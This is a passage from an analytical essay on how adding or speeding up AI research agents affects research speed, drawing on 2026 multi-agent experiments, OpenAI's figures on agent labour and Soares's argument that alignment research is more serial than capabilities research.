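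A third reader suggested that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times each, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Another proposed drawing simple dependency graphs of research, since much of the disagreement was between people who pictured a deep, narrow graph and people who pictured a wide one with many ways around a slow step. The author doubted that such drawings would add much to studying how AI companies divide their work today.

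A shortage of computing power is a separate bottleneck from serial depth and coordination. The thought experiment holds total computing power fixed, so the twentyfold guess already includes some allowance for that shortage.

### Does λ apply to faster or smarter researchers?

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares NormalCorp with AutomatedCorp, which has fifty times as many researchers, each thinking fifty times as fast. When a reader worried about duplicated insights, a co-author replied that the extra researchers help much less than the extra speed. If λ is 0.4, having fifty times as many researchers is equivalent to making each one 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times as fast. Making researchers fifty times as fast gives the full fifty-fold speedup, because nobody new has to be coordinated and each step in a chain takes less time.

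| λ | Fifty times as many researchers | Fifty times as many, each fifty times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.2 times | 109 times |
| 0.4 | 4.8 times | 239 times |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 773 times |

These figures are much higher than twentyfold because they cover only labour and leave out waiting for experiments and the shortage of chips. The author called 0.4 about the harshest value they had heard of, but published estimates for the wider economy average only about 0.2.

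So modelling all improvements in AI labour as extra researchers will underestimate the effect of faster work. If software halves the time every researcher needs for every task, research should go twice as fast. Modelling that change as a doubling of the workforce, with a λ of 0.4, gives a gain of only 32%.

This also affects Trammell's ceiling, because a company with more copies than it can use can run fewer, faster ones instead. In the earlier example, 100 chips could run either 7,500 copies at 90 tokens a second or 1,200 copies at 236. If progress is proportional to speed multiplied by the number of copies to the power of λ, the smaller, faster group makes 26% more progress when λ is 0.4. The two groups make equal progress when λ is about 0.53. The harder research is to divide, the more a company gains by using its chips for speed, at least until its researchers spend most of their time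 waiting for results.

How to count smarter researchers is less clear. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the range of tasks AI can do from the amount it can do with a given number of chips, and neither can make up for the other. But λ is still constant in this model, so it has no ceiling of the kind Trammell describes.

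Davidson and Houlden's model converts researcher quality into an equivalent number of researchers, one small step at a time. Suppose that making every researcher somewhat better speeds up research by 1.5 times, and that tripling the number of researchers would do the same. The model counts the improvement as a tripling and assumes that later improvements work the same way. By this method, a mind that speeds up research tenfold counts as about 500 times as many researchers. Even if no group of ordinary researchers that large could do what that mind does, the model would still give the right speed if each step brought the same gain. That is a large assumption, because a mind that had read and understood everything on the internet might easily make many discoveries that no group of people could, and we couldn't estimate how many from data on human researchers.

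λ could also differ between copies and people even if the copies are no faster or smarter. As a human field grows, average ability tends to fall and salaries tend to rise, and both make research seem harder to divide than it is. Neither happens with copies, though their lack of variety should lower their λ.

### Tests with teams of AI researchers

Two experiments from October 2026 come fairly close to the one Trammell wants. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents speed up kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on AI chips. The agents either worked separately, shared what they learned, or shared what they learned and also had different specialist roles. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best kernel for one task took 8.8 milliseconds when the agents worked separately, 7.4 when they shared and 6.4 when they also had roles. On another task, the three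 results differed by only 2%.

Combining sharing with roles gave the fastest kernel in all seven comparisons that produced working kernels. Sharing alone was less reliable, and with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, it made the final kernel slower on two tasks, once by 31%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that broad sharing can lead a whole team to pursue the same uncertain idea, so in their system the coordinator passes an unsolved problem to at most one other agent.

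Every team had four agents, so these results show that better organisation can make the same researchers more productive, which is one of the things Trammell wants to know. They don't show what a fifth or a fiftieth agent would add. The full system also outperformed a single agent, producing kernels that ran 8.6 times as fast as the originals on average, compared with 6.3 times for the single agent. But each agent got an hour, whether alone or in the team, so the team used more computation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure efficiency at equal computation or how results change with team size, and they had no repeated runs to show how much was luck.

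*GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used larger teams for longer. The agents had no manager and no fixed roles. Each looked through a shared record of earlier work, decided what to do next, and saved the result for others to build on. In one project, 20 agents running on GPT-6 Astra tried to improve a small language model that had to train in five minutes. In 24 hours they completed 1,465 successful tests and cut the model's error score from 0.993 to 0.905.

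Run one after another, those tests would have taken about five days. But only 288 five-minute runs fit into a day, so no chain of tests in which each depended on the one before could have been longer than that. Some of the progress depended on the order of the tests. One agent's attempt to use short sequences of words failed, another reused part of it about 21 hours later, and a third enlarged that version to produce the best model of the day. In a 72-hour project on a different design, an agent returned to a failed idea after 49.5 hours and turned it into part of the winning model. More agents might have spotted the value of these failures sooner, or they might have produced so many results that the failures were overlooked.

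The 72-hour project ran twice, with 12 agents each time. One team had eight chips for its experiments and the other had four, but they finished with almost the same error (2.890 and 2.894, compared with 3.147 for the original design). The number of chips doesn't seem to have been the project's main limit, though two runs are weak evidence.

Shah and colleagues also measured duplication. On a set of programming tasks, about one in six agents stopped without contributing because another agent had already done or started equivalent work. On mathematical proofs, fewer than 3% stopped for this reason. Waiting also slowed the work. Tasks took 49 minutes on average when agents worked in waves, with each wave starting only after the whole previous one had finished, compared with 38 minutes when each agent started as soon as a place was free.

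In the programming results, the average score rose from 73.1% with 100 agent sessions to 79.4% with 500. Only five agents ever worked at once, so the extra sessions made the run longer rather than the team larger. The results therefore don't provide the curve Trammell asked for and can't be used to estimate λ. They do show that agents can build on a growing record of work, but the researchers didn't test the same team with and without access to that record.

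Other tests give mixed results on whether small teams help. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents in three specialist groups found seven improvements to a training program in 93 experiments, though one was only a new measurement of the starting point. A single agent found none in 100 experiments, but the team's final error was only about 0.5% lower. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel raised the average best score on a programming-contest problem by 21% but brought no gain on a language-model training task much like the one in *GitSwarm*.

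With larger numbers of agents, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 agents working separately achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Agents in teams kept improving for longer. The best arrangement of 100 agents was several medium-sized teams, which did better than one big team or 100 separate agents. These results are consistent with both a limit on how many agents can usefully work together and some benefit from trying several approaches independently.

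*AIRA_2* (2026) comes closest to a general law, with a formula that predicts performance from the number of agents and the time they have. The formula assumes that performance approaches 100% as agents are added, however little time they have. Because of this assumption, it can't show whether performance would level off below 100%, though it may predict well over the range tested.

In physical research, a shortage of equipment can also limit parallel work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had a robot to test its ideas on, and adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a good way of controlling the robots. If only agents had been added, they would have had to queue for robots.

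### What OpenAI's own figures measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A growing number of its researchers were running four or more agents at once.

That measures how much agent labour goes in, not how much faster research goes. If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of human work, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 4.1 times its human staff. Its research would then go about 1.8 times as fast with a λ of 0.4, and about 2.7 times as fast with a λ of 0.7. But an hour of agent work could be worth more or less than an hour of human work, since agents work faster than people but also spend hours on attempts that fail. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that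 are hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

In the newer figures, the agents' success rate varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing code for running models. These numbers come from OpenAI's follow-up under the same title, published in November.

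The success rate on separate tasks gives some idea of how many tasks agents can complete in a row without help. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each has an independent 46% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed the first time is about 2%. A person would have to step in on about half of the tasks. Running more agents helps if someone can quickly tell which attempt succeeded, but otherwise it mostly gives people more to check. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

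None of these figures shows what would happen if OpenAI doubled the number of agents and changed nothing else. OpenAI could find out by randomly assigning research teams different limits on how many agents they can run, which would be much easier than randomly assigning human staff.

### Is alignment research more serial?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In a 2022 post on the website LessWrong, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that alignment research depends more than capabilities research on steps that must be done one after another. If so, adding researchers would help capabilities research more than alignment research.

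Soares illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years and can't be sped up. If very capable AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 years of divisible work but brings that AI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too short to finish the long pieces. Soares used this example to reject a common defence of research that advances both alignment and AI capabilities, that it helps alignment more.

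The claim is strongest for theory. Many people can observe how existing models behave, and Soares accepted that this kind of alignment work divides well. But if researchers lack the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals, someone has to find those concepts before others can build on them, and a new generation may have to learn them before taking the next step. The Polymath project on prime gaps is consistent with this, since individuals found the better method. Capabilities researchers can often make progress without such concepts by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a score.

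The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of how long the chains are. Nobody has a dependency graph for alignment, so the 25 years are a guess, and a better method might need far fewer steps. Capabilities research also has long chains, including training runs that take months. Much alignment work now consists of experiments with measurable results. One task in *AREAL-RSI* was to make a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. With the weaker model, the team scored 35.5 and a single agent scored 11.3, but with GPT-6 Astra both scored about 81. So a team can sometimes make faster progress on a safety problem that has a score, but the problems Soares had in mind don't have one yet.

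Fast AI researchers would also shorten chains that consist of thinking. At fifty times human speed, 25 years of thought take six months. If a fifth of those years were spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, the chain would still take nearly five and a half years. OpenAI hopes to use automated researchers for alignment in this way, but writes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

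Whether automation favours alignment or capabilities would then depend on how much it speeds up each researcher and how much it increases their number. Suppose a company gets fifty times as many researchers in both fields, each fifty times as fast, and that λ is 0.4 for capabilities and zero for the serial part of alignment. If we ignore waits and the shortage of chips, capabilities research would go about 240 times as fast and the serial alignment work only 50 times as fast. The whole difference comes from the extra copies, because the speed helps both equally. A company that accepted Soares's argument could reduce the gap by running fewer, faster copies, or by assigning most of the extra ones to the alignment work that can be divided.
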